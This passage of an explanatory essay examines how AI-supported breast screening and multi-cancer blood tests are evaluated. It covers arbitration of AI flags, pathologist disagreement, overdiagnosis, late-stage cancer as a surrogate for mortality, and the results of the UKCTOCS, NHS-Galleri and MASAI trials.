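Researchers have to wait for cancers to surface before they can learn whether dismissed flags were correct. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, avoided the wait by using old mammograms from two London screening centres, mostly from 2016. They replaced the second human reader with a Google AI program. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then decided the cases that each centre's rules would have sent to arbitration, the British equivalent of the consensus conference. Their decisions did not affect anyone's care, but the women's records showed what had happened in the 39 months after screening.

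The pairs overruled the AI's call for a recall in 2,400 women. Of these, 2,307 had no cancer during the follow-up and 93 did. How many errors the reviewers introduced depends on how long one is willing to wait:

| Cancers counted | Total | Share of the 2,400 |
|---|---|---|
| Found at the same screening | 13 | 0.5% |
| Plus interval cancers | 41 | 1.7% |
| Plus cancers found at the next screening round | 93 | 3.9% |

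We know about the 13 cancers only because the original readers had recalled the women years earlier. If the pairs' decisions had been real, those women would not have had a biopsy, and an evaluator looking at biopsy results would have counted none of the 93.

With the invented weight of 50 false recalls per missed cancer, review comes out ahead if we count 41 cancers as errors and well behind if we count all 93, so the result depends on which of the later cancers were errors. Warren and colleagues knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 women. The AI had marked at least one cancer correctly in 48 of them, though in 20 of those it had also marked other places. In the other 36, it had marked only the wrong place. I think it's hard to call it a mistake when a reader dismisses a mark on healthy tissue, even if a cancer later appears elsewhere in the breast.

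The readers could also compare new mammograms with old ones, which the software could not do. Three quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, compared with about half of all the women in the AI group who went to arbitration. A spot that hasn't changed in three years usually looks reassuring, but this may have misled the readers in some of these cases.

Arbitration removed most of the AI's apparent advantage. Before arbitration, either the first reader or the AI had flagged 32.4% of the women who later had interval cancers. After arbitration, only 8.8% of these women were selected for recall when a person and the AI had done the initial reading, compared with 5.9% when two people had done it. Arbitration also increased the share of cancer-free women who were correctly cleared, from 88.2% to 96.8%.

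Even a correctly placed mark doesn't prove that there was a cancer to find at the time, because some women would have developed cancer whether or not anyone had flagged them. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) gives a sense of how many, using data from Norwegian screening without AI. Consensus panels dismissed 30,242 examinations that at least one radiologist had flagged, and 117 of the women had an interval cancer within two years. At the rate among women whom neither radiologist had flagged, about 51 would have had one. By this rough calculation, a little over half of the 117 cancers were connected with whatever the radiologist had seen.

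Only four of the 117 cancers were still confined to the milk ducts, and the invasive tumours had a median diameter of 20 millimetres. The next screening found cancer in another 277 women whose AI flags had been dismissed.

An AI flag may also indicate higher risk before there is anything to biopsy. *Mammography Study Shows Elevated Future Breast Cancer Risk with Initial Concordance* (Hall, 2025) reports a Korean study of 82,899 women by Kim and colleagues. Women flagged by the AI but not the radiologist were 2.3 times as likely to develop breast cancer within five years as women flagged by neither. Kim and colleagues suggest that the software may have detected either hidden cancers or changes that come before cancer. A biopsy at the time would have confirmed only the hidden cancers. The women were young (mean age 43) and most had dense breasts, so the ratio may not apply to an ordinary European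 programme.

Biopsy results alone understate the errors that reviewers introduce, while follow-up tends to overstate them. Claims that AI was "right earlier" need the same caution. Radboudumc's *AI also assesses Dutch mammograms better than radiologists* says that when the AI raises what looks like a false alarm, a tumour often appears in a later scan. The underlying study, *AI as an independent second reader* (van Winkel, Peters and colleagues, 2025), simulated recalls by one radiologist plus an AI program in 42,236 Dutch mammograms. Of 2,112 recalls, 282 were for cancers that screening had found at the time, and 67 were for cancers that emerged over the next four years. The other 1,763 recalls, some of them the radiologist's, were followed by no cancer in that time, so only about one in 27 apparent false alarms preceded a cancer.

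### How far pathologists agree

A biopsy result can be wrong, because a pathologist has to interpret the tissue and some tissue is hard to interpret. Two important diagnoses fall between normal tissue and invasive cancer: atypia, in which cells look abnormal but aren't cancerous, and ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which cancerous cells remain inside the milk ducts. Screening programmes count DCIS as a detected cancer and atypia as a false alarm, so the pathologist's choice between them determines whether the AI's flag is counted as correct.

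Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, compared practising pathologists' diagnoses with those of a reference panel of three specialists. The pathologists agreed with the panel in 75.3% of 6,900 readings. Agreement was 96% for slides that the panel called invasive cancer, 87% for benign tissue without atypia and 84% for DCIS, but only 48% for atypia.

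Diagnostic concordance is probably higher in ordinary practice than in *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens*. Elmore and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases, as their summary acknowledges, and gave the pathologists one slide per case with no chance to ask a colleague. Most real biopsies are also clearly benign or clearly invasive. But a reviewer may well judge a disproportionate number of borderline lesions, since obvious cancers rarely cause disagreement. In the Norwegian data, DCIS made up 25% of the screen-detected cancers flagged by only one radiologist and 16% of those flagged by both.

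The panel's diagnosis is also a judgement. It gives a consistent reference point, but even when three specialists agree that a lesion is DCIS, they can't tell whether it would ever have harmed the woman.

### Overdiagnosis and the missing gold standard

Some DCIS becomes invasive if left alone, and some never does. In a case of overdiagnosis, the pathologist may be right about the cells, but the woman has surgery she didn't need. The flag is then a success when judged by the biopsy, but a false alarm when judged by the final outcome.

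This matters for AI because software may find a different mix of cancers. In the German study, the adjusted detection rate was one cancer per 1,000 women higher with AI support. DCIS rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 and accounted for more than half of the increase. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, a difference that chance could explain. Some of the extra DCIS would presumably have become dangerous, but the detection rate can't show how much. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that screening found 338 cancers in MASAI's AI group and 262 in its control group, and the same uncertainty applies to that difference.

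Van Winkel and colleagues, quoted in Allegretto's *AI shows promise as second reader in breast cancer screening*, argue that the extra cancers in their Dutch study do not add to overdiagnosis, because all of them were later found. This argument works well for the 29 interval cancers, which had generally caused symptoms. It is weaker for the 38 later cancers, because a later screening may have found some of them, and a cancer detected only by screening can be an overdiagnosis no matter which screening detects it.

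Adamson and Welch (2019), in *Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem*, see a deeper problem in how developers train diagnostic software on images that pathologists have labelled as cancer or not cancer, and then judge it by how well it reproduces such labels. The labels describe how tissue looks at one moment, but doctors and patients care about what the tumour will do. As Healthcare IT News quotes them, cancer is "a tumor destined to cause symptoms" or death. No one can see that in a slide, and for early lesions pathologists often disagree even about what the slide shows. There is therefore no gold standard, meaning no test that settles the diagnosis beyond dispute, and software can become more consistent than people without becoming more accurate.

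Adamson and Welch suggest that software could learn an intermediate category for lesions that pathologists disagree about, instead of forcing every lesion into one of two categories. In a newspaper article, they add that disagreement is useful information for patients. Someone with an early-stage cancer should be more hopeful if some pathologists doubted that it was cancer than if all of them thought it was obviously cancer.

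If they are right, biopsies can put a reviewer's decision in the wrong box of the four-case table. In the earlier example with 12 hidden cancers, suppose that three would never have caused harm. By dismissing those three, the panel spared the women unnecessary treatment, so it introduced 9 errors and prevented 591. If 10 of the 80 confirmed cancers were also harmless, the panel let 10 more wrong flags stand than the biopsies suggest. An evaluator who knew these shares could correct the totals, but nobody can identify which women had the harmless cancers.

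One can still defend the biopsy as the best quick check on false alarms, because Adamson and Welch's argument is about what a positive result means. If a woman has no cancer under any definition, their argument doesn't apply and the flag was a false alarm. A needle can miss its target, and pathologists sometimes misread benign tissue, but no other test gives such a direct answer within weeks. Interval cancers reveal missed cancers, not false alarms. Confirming that a woman cleared without a biopsy is cancer-free takes much longer. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a Norwegian review of mammograms with high AI scores, counted a woman as cancer-free only after two further negative screening rounds.

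Benign biopsies can give an unfair comparison of false alarms by an AI and by radiologists. *Effect of Benign Biopsy Findings on an Artificial Intelligence–Based Cancer Detector* looked at women whose biopsies after screening were benign. The screening radiologists' recalls had led to 57% of these biopsies, whereas the AI would have flagged only 15% of the women. This comparison favors the AI because the radiologists' own suspicions had put many of the women in the sample, while women whom only the AI would have sent for a needless biopsy had little chance of being in it. Among healthy women who had no biopsy, the AI flagged more than the radiologists recalled (3.6% versus 2.8%).

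## Do tumour size and stage at detection predict deaths averted?

A biopsy can show that a flagged woman has cancer, but not whether finding it then helped her. Evaluators therefore also look at how far the cancer had developed. Tumour size is usually the tumour's largest diameter in millimetres. Nodal status records whether cancer cells have reached the nearby lymph nodes. Stage combines these two with any spread to distant organs. McGill University's *This Blood Test Screens for Cancer. Should You Vote for It?* describes a scale on which a stage I cancer is small and confined to one organ, a stage II cancer is larger and may have begun to reach nearby lymph nodes, a stage III cancer has grown into neighbouring tissue, and a stage IV cancer has formed a new tumour elsewhere in the body. Researchers usually count stages III and IV as late.

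People whose cancer is found at a late stage are more likely to die of it, so a screening programme that reduces late-stage cancers should also reduce deaths. More than 90% of women with stage I ovarian cancer survive for five years, compared with 27% at stage III and 13% at stage IV (Menon, Gentry-Maharaj and colleagues, 2021, *Ovarian cancer population screening and mortality after long-term follow-up*). Researchers also know the stage at detection years before they can count deaths.

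Stage is a coarse measure, though. Under the traditional rules, a breast tumour that hasn't reached the lymph nodes is stage I up to 20 millimetres and stage II just above that. If AI-supported reading finds a tumour at 19 millimetres instead of 21, the stage changes but the woman's outlook hardly does. She probably gains more if it finds one at 8 millimetres instead of 19, but both sizes are stage I. Rebolj, Brentnall and colleagues (2025), in *Late-Stage Outcomes as Surrogates for Mortality in Cancer Screening Trials*, suggest that finer detail about tumours could be more informative in such cases.

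### Why an earlier stage may not save a life

Suppose screening finds N cancers early that doctors would otherwise have found late. Then

deaths averted = N × (risk of death if found late − risk of death if found early)

Both risks refer to the same N patients. A trial can estimate N by comparing a screened group with an unscreened one, but nobody observes both risks because doctors find each patient's cancer only once. Survival figures like those for ovarian cancer are a poor substitute because they exaggerate the benefit.

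One reason is lead time, which is how much earlier screening finds a cancer than symptoms would. Suppose a man's cancer would cause symptoms in 2030 and kill him in 2033. If screening finds it in 2027 and he still dies in 2033, his survival after diagnosis doubles from three years to six, but he doesn't live any longer.

Screening also catches slow-growing tumours more often than fast-growing ones. If a tumour is detectable for four years before it causes symptoms, an annual test has several chances to find it. If it is detectable for only six months, there is a 50% chance that no test falls within that period. The patients whom screening moves from a late stage to an early one therefore tend to have less dangerous cancers.

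Suppose that 100 people would have a late-stage diagnosis without screening. Fifty of them have slow tumours and a 30% risk of dying, and fifty have fast tumours and an 80% risk, so we'd expect 55 deaths. Screening finds 20 of the slow tumours and 5 of the fast ones early, and early treatment halves each of those patients' risk. This averts three deaths among the patients with slow tumours and two among those with fast ones. Late-stage diagnoses fall by 25%, but deaths fall by only 9%, from 55 to 50.

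Detecting a cancer early sometimes makes almost no difference to the risk of death. *The National Health Service–Galleri multicancer screening trial*, a paper on the design of a large blood test trial, describes some cancers as "born to be bad", so aggressive that treatment fails even at an early stage. Other cancers respond so well to late-stage treatment that early detection adds little. If the risk of death is 85% when doctors find a cancer late and 80% when they find it early, finding 100 such cancers early instead of late averts five deaths, the same number as if the risks were 8% and 3%.

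*Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* proposes a series of checks, beginning with whether survival differs by stage in cancer registries. If it doesn't differ for a given cancer, advanced stage is a poor candidate for a surrogate there. But a large difference doesn't prove that the surrogate works, since lead time and slow-growing tumours can also produce one.

### Late-stage cancers per person screened

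A programme can report late-stage cancers either as a count per person screened or as a share of all the cancers it finds. Only the count corresponds to N in the formula. For example, a programme might screen two equal groups of women, one in the usual way and the other with new software.

| | Usual screening | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Late-stage cancers | 40 | 38 |
| Early-stage cancers | 60 | 102 |
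| All cancers | 100 | 140 |
| Late-stage share | 40% | 27% |

The late-stage share falls by about a third, but the number of late-stage diagnoses falls by only 5%. The software prevented two late-stage diagnoses, so it can't have averted more than two deaths that way. Most of the fall in the share comes from the 42 extra early cancers. Some of these would have been found later anyway, and others may be overdiagnosed. A programme could lower its late-stage share just by finding more harmless tumours.

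Average tumour size has the same flaw. If 100 tumours average 20 millimetres and the software finds 40 more of 8 millimetres each, the average drops to about 17 millimetres, even though none of the original 100 was any smaller when it was found.

Rebolj and colleagues divide all late-stage diagnoses since the start of a trial by the years of follow-up of everyone enrolled, with or without cancer. Extra early diagnoses therefore can't dilute this rate. But the rate in the screened group can be too high early in a trial, because the first round of screening finds some late-stage cancers before they cause symptoms, while the equivalent cancers in the unscreened group are still undiagnosed.

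### Three meta-analyses

In a study led by researchers at the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), Feng and colleagues analysed 41 randomised cancer screening trials. For each trial, they compared the percentage reduction in late-stage (stage III–IV) cancers with the percentage reduction in deaths from the cancer. The correlation between the two was 0.92 for lung cancer, 0.70 for breast cancer and 0.39 for colorectal cancer. IARC's *Cancer screening metrics* (2024) summarises the results as showing that late-stage cancer may be a suitable substitute for deaths in some types of cancer but not in others.

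Dai, Georg Luebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Strong association between reduction of late-stage cancers and reduction of cancer-specific mortality*, reached a much more favourable conclusion from 33 trials covering seven types of cancer. They fitted a straight line to the trials' results, giving more weight to those that measured the effect on deaths more precisely. Five of the seven authors worked for GRAIL, a company whose cancer blood test was then in a trial that relied on late-stage diagnoses.

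Rebolj and colleagues assembled the largest collection, 57 trials with 61 comparisons. Across all cancers, the correlation was 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.84). Dai and colleagues reported R squared, so the table below shows squared correlations for the other two analyses. The number of trials is in brackets.

| Cancer | Feng and colleagues | Dai and colleagues | Rebolj and colleagues |
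|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 0.85 (12) | 0.79 (12) | 0.83 (14) |
| Breast | 0.49 (6) | 0.94 (5) | 0.62 (13) |
| Colorectal | 0.15 (11) | 0.75 (8) | 0.34 (11) |
| Prostate | 0.48, in the wrong direction (4) | 0.98 (4) | – |
| Ovarian | 0.98 (4) | – | – |

The analyses agree well on lung cancer but not at all on prostate cancer. With four prostate trials each, Dai and colleagues found an almost perfect fit, while Feng and colleagues found a correlation of −0.69, meaning that trials with larger falls in late-stage cancer tended to have smaller falls in deaths. The confidence interval for that correlation ran from −0.99 to 0.81, so the true correlation could be strongly negative or strongly positive. With so few trials, the choice of weights can determine the result. The prostate trials listed by Rebolj and colleagues range from 1,134 men to 415,537. An ordinary correlation gives them all equal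 influence, but Dai and colleagues used a method in which the most precise trials dominate.

The definition of "late" matters too. In the colorectal trials, Dai and colleagues' R squared rose from 0.75 to 0.93 when they counted only stage IV. For breast cancer, *Cell-Free DNA–Based Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test in an Asymptomatic Screening Population (NHS-Galleri)* cites a meta-analysis that used a much broader category than stages III and IV, which included any tumour of at least 20 millimetres. The mix of trials also differs. Four of the 13 breast trials in the largest collection tested examination by hand, either by a health worker or by the woman herself, rather than mammography.

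GRAIL had an obvious interest in a favourable result, but that doesn't explain the whole disagreement. Stephen Duffy of Queen Mary University of London co-wrote both the Dai and Rebolj analyses, and Ruth Etzioni of the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center co-wrote both the Feng and Rebolj analyses. Most cancers have so few trials that reasonable analysts can get very different answers.

### What a correlation of 0.69 can predict

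A new trial can measure the effect on late-stage cancer before the effect on deaths. If the two effects follow a bell curve with correlation r, the late-stage result narrows the range of plausible effects on deaths to √(1 − r²) of its earlier width. The range shrinks by only 28% when r = 0.69, and by 59% at the lung cancer correlation of 0.91.

This calculation wrongly treats the correlation as exact. Small trials measure both effects imprecisely, which tends to make the association look weaker than it is. But many of the people who die of cancer were also diagnosed at a late stage. If one trial group happens to include more aggressive cancers, both counts rise together, which can make the association look stronger.

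Rebolj and colleagues also checked whether each trial's estimated effect on deaths fell within the 95% confidence interval for its effect on late-stage cancer. It did in 56 of 61 comparisons, but imprecise trials pass this test more easily because their intervals are wide. Of the 19 comparisons where screening clearly reduced late-stage cancer, 16 passed (84%), compared with 40 of the other 42 (95%). A trial can also pass when screening prevents few deaths. If late-stage cancer fell by 20%, with an interval from 2% to 35%, a 3% fall in deaths would count as agreement.

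Feng and colleagues also estimated the slope of the line at 0.75 for lung cancer, 0.40 for colorectal cancer and 0.28 for breast cancer. If one breast screening trial reduced late-stage cancer by 10 percentage points more than another, we'd expect it to reduce deaths by only about 3 percentage points more. An AI system that modestly reduces late-stage breast cancer might therefore reduce deaths by too little for any realistic trial to detect.

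These estimates also come mostly from older trials that tested screening itself rather than a new way of reading the results. All but one of the 13 breast trials in the Rebolj collection began before 2000, and better treatment since then may have changed how much early detection helps. Most of the 57 trials compared screening with usual care. Only one, in Finland, compared two ways of reading the same kind of sample. It tested Papnet, which used neural networks to pick out suspicious cells in cervical smears for a person to check.

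### The UKCTOCS ovarian cancer trial

The UK Collaborative Trial of Ovarian Cancer Screening (UKCTOCS) is the usual example of a stage shift that didn't save lives. Menon and colleagues randomly assigned 202,638 women aged 50 to 74 to annual ultrasound, annual blood tests followed by ultrasound where needed, or no screening. In the blood-test group, an algorithm tracked each woman's level of CA125, a protein that ovarian tumours often release, and classified her risk as normal, intermediate or elevated. Screening ended in 2011, and the researchers followed the women until June 2020, for a median of 16.3 years.

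The table compares women who had the blood tests with women who had no screening.

| Outcome | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stage I | 47.2% higher | 19.7% to 81.1% higher |
| Stage I or II | 39.2% higher | 16.1% to 66.9% higher |
| Stage III or IV | 10.2% lower | 21.3% lower to 2.4% higher |
| Stage IV | 24.5% lower | 2.0% to 41.8% lower |
| Deaths from the disease | about 4% lower | about 17% lower to 10% higher |

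The last row is a rough calculation from 296 deaths among 50,625 women in the blood test group and 619 among 101,314 in the unscreened group. Menon and colleagues found no significant reduction in deaths in either screened group. Overdiagnosis explains little of the difference between the stage results and the deaths, because the blood test group had 522 ovarian cancers in total, only about 14 more than we'd expect from the unscreened group's rate.

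An earlier analysis, at a median follow-up of 11.1 years, had seemed more promising, with deaths an estimated 11% lower in the blood test group. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the two groups' death curves seemed to be moving apart, so the researchers kept following the women.

Menon and colleagues concluded that the fall in stage III–IV cancer was too small to save lives, and that screening trials should use deaths as their main outcome. The NHS-Galleri design paper also suggests that the shift may have been too small, or that screening may not have found the cancers early enough. These explanations are compatible, and the stage III–IV count was a fairly good guide to deaths in this trial. It fell by about 10% and deaths fell by about 4%, neither significantly, and the data don't exclude a 10% fall in deaths. But anyone who looked only at stage I or stage IV would have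 expected a clear benefit.

UKCTOCS can fit the correlation of 0.99 that Feng and colleagues found for ovarian cancer because trials can lie close to a line even when all of them have small effects on both outcomes. The correlation is based on only four comparisons, and its confidence interval runs from 0.51 to 1.00. Since no ovarian screening trial had been shown to save lives, these comparisons suggest that a small fall in late-stage cancer brings little benefit. It is still unknown whether a large fall would save many lives.

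### The NHS-Galleri trial

The NHS-Galleri trial evaluated Galleri, GRAIL's blood test, which looks for chemical marks on DNA that tumours shed into the blood. A machine-learned classifier decides whether the pattern of marks suggests cancer and, if so, where the cancer probably is. The trial included 142,250 people aged 50 to 77 in England (GRAIL, 2026), who gave blood up to three times, a year apart. The laboratory tested the samples from half the participants and stored the rest. Doctors investigated the positive results.

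The primary endpoint, the result by which the researchers had agreed to judge the trial, was the number of stage III–IV diagnoses in 12 types of cancer. These include lung, colorectal, ovarian and pancreatic cancer but not breast or prostate cancer, according to Fierce Biotech's *Grail stock craters as key NHS-Galleri cancer blood test trial fails*. The researchers hoped for a 20% reduction.

The main results appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in September 2026, with a companion paper in *Nature Medicine*. The tested group had 706 late-stage cancers and the control group had 688, according to zougla.gr's *Μπορεί μια εξέταση αίματος να αλλάξει το μέλλον της έγκαιρης διάγνωσης*. The target of a 20% reduction would have meant about 138 fewer in the tested group, but there were 18 more. That difference could easily be due to chance. However, a rough 95% confidence interval from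 these counts runs from 8% fewer to 14% more, so the test almost certainly didn't come close to its target within this follow-up.

An independent forecast had been more optimistic. *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points* (Gogebakan, Lange and colleagues, 2025) simulated the trial and estimated a 6% to 23% reduction in late-stage cancer over three years. One limitation is that the test misses many cancers. *First papers published from major NHS cancer blood test trial* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that only around a third of people with cancer tested positive, although fewer than 0.5% of people without cancer did.

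#### The argument over stage IV

The stage IV results looked better. According to NHS-Galleri, stage IV diagnoses of the 12 cancers were 9% lower in the first round of testing, 22% lower in the second and 26% lower in the third. Over the whole trial they were 14% lower, but this difference was not statistically significant (Levin-Scherz, 2026, *Grail multicancer early detection test*). Since combined stage III and IV diagnoses rose by 18, stage III diagnoses must have risen by 18 more than stage IV diagnoses fell.

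GRAIL's Harpal Kumar argues that some of the additional stage III cancers would otherwise have reached stage IV, and that others match cancers in the control group that doctors haven't found yet. Charles Swanton, one of the trial's chief investigators, says that for many cancers there is "a real gulf in outlook" between a stage IV diagnosis and an earlier one, because doctors can more often aim for a cure before the cancer has spread to distant organs. Dai and colleagues' colorectal analysis found a stronger fit for stage IV, which supports this view, at least for that cancer.

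Others see no reason to change the standard after the result. Adewole Adamson, who with Welch criticised training AI on pathologists' labels, told reporters that the trial had failed, "end of story" (quoted in Newsmax, *Study*, 2026). According to the editorial published with the main paper, the test was not ready for population-wide screening. An advisory panel to the US Food and Drug Administration nevertheless voted in September 2026 to recommend approval, although its members wanted to remove the word "early" from the product label (tuzarapost, *New Blood Test Claims to Detect 50‑Plus Cancers Before Symptoms*, 2026).

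In UKCTOCS, a trial of ovarian cancer screening, stage IV diagnoses fell by 24.5%, a larger and statistically significant reduction, but deaths didn't clearly fall, so there is reason for caution about stage IV. Ovarian cancer may be an unfavourable example, since survival at stage III is also poor. But NHS-Galleri covers 12 types of cancer, and the benefit of moving from stage IV to stage III varies among them. Dai and colleagues also found that trials with no reduction in late-stage cancer had little or no reduction in deaths.

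The improvement from round to round is hard to interpret. Suppose the first round of testing finds a stage IV lung cancer that would otherwise have caused symptoms a year later. That cancer counts in the first round, while an equivalent cancer in the control group counts in the second. The test then appears to reduce stage IV cancers in the second round, although nobody has avoided a stage IV diagnosis. Adding up the cancers from all rounds removes this distortion if the follow-up is long enough.

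Longer follow-up will also test GRAIL's explanation. The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* reports 3,637 cancers of all types in the tested group and 3,400 in the control group. If the test mainly brought diagnoses forward, the control group should gradually catch up. If the control group doesn't catch up, some of the 237 extra cancers were probably overdiagnosed. The researchers plan to repeat the stage analysis with another 12 months of data.

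#### When deaths will be known

The trial's designers planned to report cancer deaths two years after the stage results, which suggests about 2028, though the trial website gives the timing only as a few years from now. Even then, the answer may not be clear. Gogebakan and colleagues predicted a 6% to 9% reduction in cancer deaths over five years, but they assumed that late-stage cancer would fall. Levin-Scherz notes that the trial was too small to detect a difference in deaths.

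Five years may also be too soon. According to *UKCTOCS update*, deaths in the Swedish Two-County mammography trial began to fall about four years after women entered it. In UKCTOCS, an apparent reduction in deaths took about seven years to emerge, and most of it disappeared with longer follow-up.

The link between stage and death also differs among the cancers that a multi-cancer test looks for. Two tests could prevent the same number of late-stage diagnoses, one mainly in lung cancer and the other mainly in colorectal cancer, but avert different numbers of deaths. One of the researchers on the Feng analysis made this point in The Cancer Letter's *Pooled analysis questions reliability of an endpoint used in multi-cancer detection trials*, and added that many of the cancers these tests detect have no past screening trials from which to estimate the link. GRAIL defended its endpoint and replied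 that the Feng analysis was based on screening for single cancers.

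## Did early results from AI breast screening agree with later ones?

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) in Sweden has reported results for the same software three times. The 2023 and 2025 results were based on cancers that radiologists found at screening, and the 2026 results were based on interval cancers. Comparing them shows how well an early surrogate predicted an intermediate outcome.

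A screening programme can raise its detection rate by finding more harmless tumours, but that won't reduce its interval cancers, because those are usually found when they cause symptoms. Interval cancers also tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening.

### How the trial worked

Between 12 April 2021 and 7 December 2022, 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden entered the trial. A computer randomly assigned each completed mammogram to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists without AI. In the AI group, Transpara version 1.7.0 scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest, about 92% of the total.

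The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 or more they could also turn on marks showing suspicious areas. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), the researchers explain that they wanted the score to influence the radiologists. A low score was meant to make them less likely to raise a false alarm, and a high score to make them less likely to miss a cancer.

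The radiologists still made every decision. They were instructed to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of these women. MASAI therefore tested the software and the radiologists together. Because the trial had no group in which the software decided alone, it can't show how many errors the radiologists prevented.

The design also carried a risk that might not show up in detection figures. If a low score made the only reader careless, she could miss a cancer, and no biopsy would reveal it. The cancer might appear only months later, between screenings.

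### The verdicts of 2023 and 2025

Kristina Lång, who led the trial, and her team planned a safety check after 80,000 women. They would consider stopping the trial if AI-supported reading found only 3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of the usual 5. This threshold was lenient, since a system that found 4 per 1,000 would have passed while missing a fifth of the cancers that ordinary reading finds. AI-supported reading found 244 cancers (6.1 per 1,000 women), compared with 203 (5.1 per 1,000) in the control group. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052). The researchers had a preliminary count by September 2022, 17 months after the first woman entered the trial, and they let the trial continue.

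Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, then analysed the results for all the women. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, a 29% higher rate with AI (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). Radiologists did 44% fewer readings for the AI group (61,248 against 109,692). The number of false alarms was similar, with 772 in the AI group and 765 in the control group.

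The AI group's advantage in cancer detection had grown from 20% to 29%. Subtracting the early counts from the later ones gives 94 additional cancers in the AI group and 59 in the control group, among about 13,000 additional women in each. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had learned to work with the software and perhaps trusted it more. That is plausible, but with so few cancers, chance could also explain the change.

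Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ. The extra invasive cancers were mainly small. The AI group had 58 more invasive tumours of up to 20 millimetres, but about the same number of larger ones (44 against 48). The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* treats the small, invasive tumours without lymph node involvement as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. But we'd expect a more sensitive method to find extra small tumours at a first screening whether the result was benefit or overdiagnosis. If the software is finding dangerous cancers early, there should be fewer large tumours later.

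The evidence from the tumours' biology is mixed. Of the 53 extra invasive cancers, 33 were grade I, the least abnormal-looking kind. But the AI group had 16 triple-negative cancers, a type with a poor outlook, compared with 6 in the control group. Cases of the lowest grade of ductal carcinoma in situ, the kind most likely to be harmless, did not increase.

### The interval cancer result

Gommers and colleagues counted interval cancers over two years of follow-up and published the result in January 2026.

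| Published | Women analysed | Outcome per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 80,020 | Cancers found at screening | 6.1 | 5.1 | 1.2 (1.0 to 1.5) |
| February 2025 | 105,915 | Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 | 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51) |
| January 2026 | 105,915 | Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 | 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |

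The interval cancer rate was 12% lower in the AI group, with about 82 interval cancers compared with 93 in the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). The data are compatible with a range from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

The trial nevertheless met its main goal of showing non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. The researchers chose a margin of 20% more interval cancers, taking into account the reading that AI would save. The upper end of the confidence interval was 18%, just inside that margin.

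MASAI was far too small to confirm a 12% reduction. By a standard calculation, a trial would need more than half a million women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

Gommers and colleagues also reported that the AI group had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), larger than 20 millimetres (38 against 48) or of the more aggressive molecular types (43 against 59). These are secondary findings, and the trial did not have the statistical power to compare them formally (Contemporary OB/GYN, 2026). Even for the aggressive types, where the gap is widest, a rough confidence interval runs from 51% fewer to 8% more. According to The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*, women screened with AI were less likely to have such cancers later, but these results are too imprecise to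 support that claim.

Combining the large tumours from both analyses gives a count per woman screened, which finding extra small tumours doesn't lower. The AI group had 82 large tumours (44 found at screening and 38 between screenings), and the control group had 96 (48 and 48). The AI group therefore had about 15% fewer, as hoped, but chance could explain the difference (the rough interval is 37% fewer to 14% more).

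One later result was statistically significant. Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without (p = 0.031). The European position paper cites this as confirming the role of AI in screening. But sensitivity is the number of screen-detected cancers divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so finding any extra tumour raises it, even a harmless one. If the AI group had found its 76 extra cancers but had the same 93 interval cancers as the group without AI, its sensitivity would have been 338 / (338 + 93), or 78.4%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore comes from the increase in detection, which was already known.

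### What were the other extra cancers?

Detection rose by 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women (from 5.0 to 6.4), while interval cancers fell by 0.21 per 1,000 (from 1.76 to 1.55). That is about one fewer interval cancer for every seven extra cancers detected. But even if the rise in detection is taken as given, the interval cancer results are compatible both with one fewer for every two extra detections and with no reduction at all.

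On the central estimate, 11 of the 76 extra detections replaced interval cancers. Because the women were randomly assigned, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Some of the other 65 detections may be cancers that ordinary reading would have found at the next screening. Others may be slower-growing cancers that would have surfaced years later, and some may be overdiagnosed. Later screening rounds could help tell these apart.

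| If the 65 were mainly... | At the next round, the AI group should have... | After many years, the excess should... |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers brought forward from the next round | Clearly fewer cancers than the control group | Already have gone |
| Slower cancers | Slightly fewer | Shrink gradually |
| Overdiagnosed cancers | About as many | Remain |

The next round could therefore show which cancers AI had found just one screening early, but separating slow cancers from harmless ones would take longer. If the 65 included cancers that would have become dangerous within two years, the AI group should have fewer large tumours at the next round.

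The table assumes that both groups have ordinary double reading from then on. If the control group switches to AI, the software will find harmless tumours there too, and the totals will converge whether or not the 65 were harmless. If only the AI group continues with AI, it may keep finding new cancers earlier, and the excess could persist even without overdiagnosis. Lång said in AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that her team plans to study the next round and the longer-term effect on advanced cancers.

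### Deciding on detection alone

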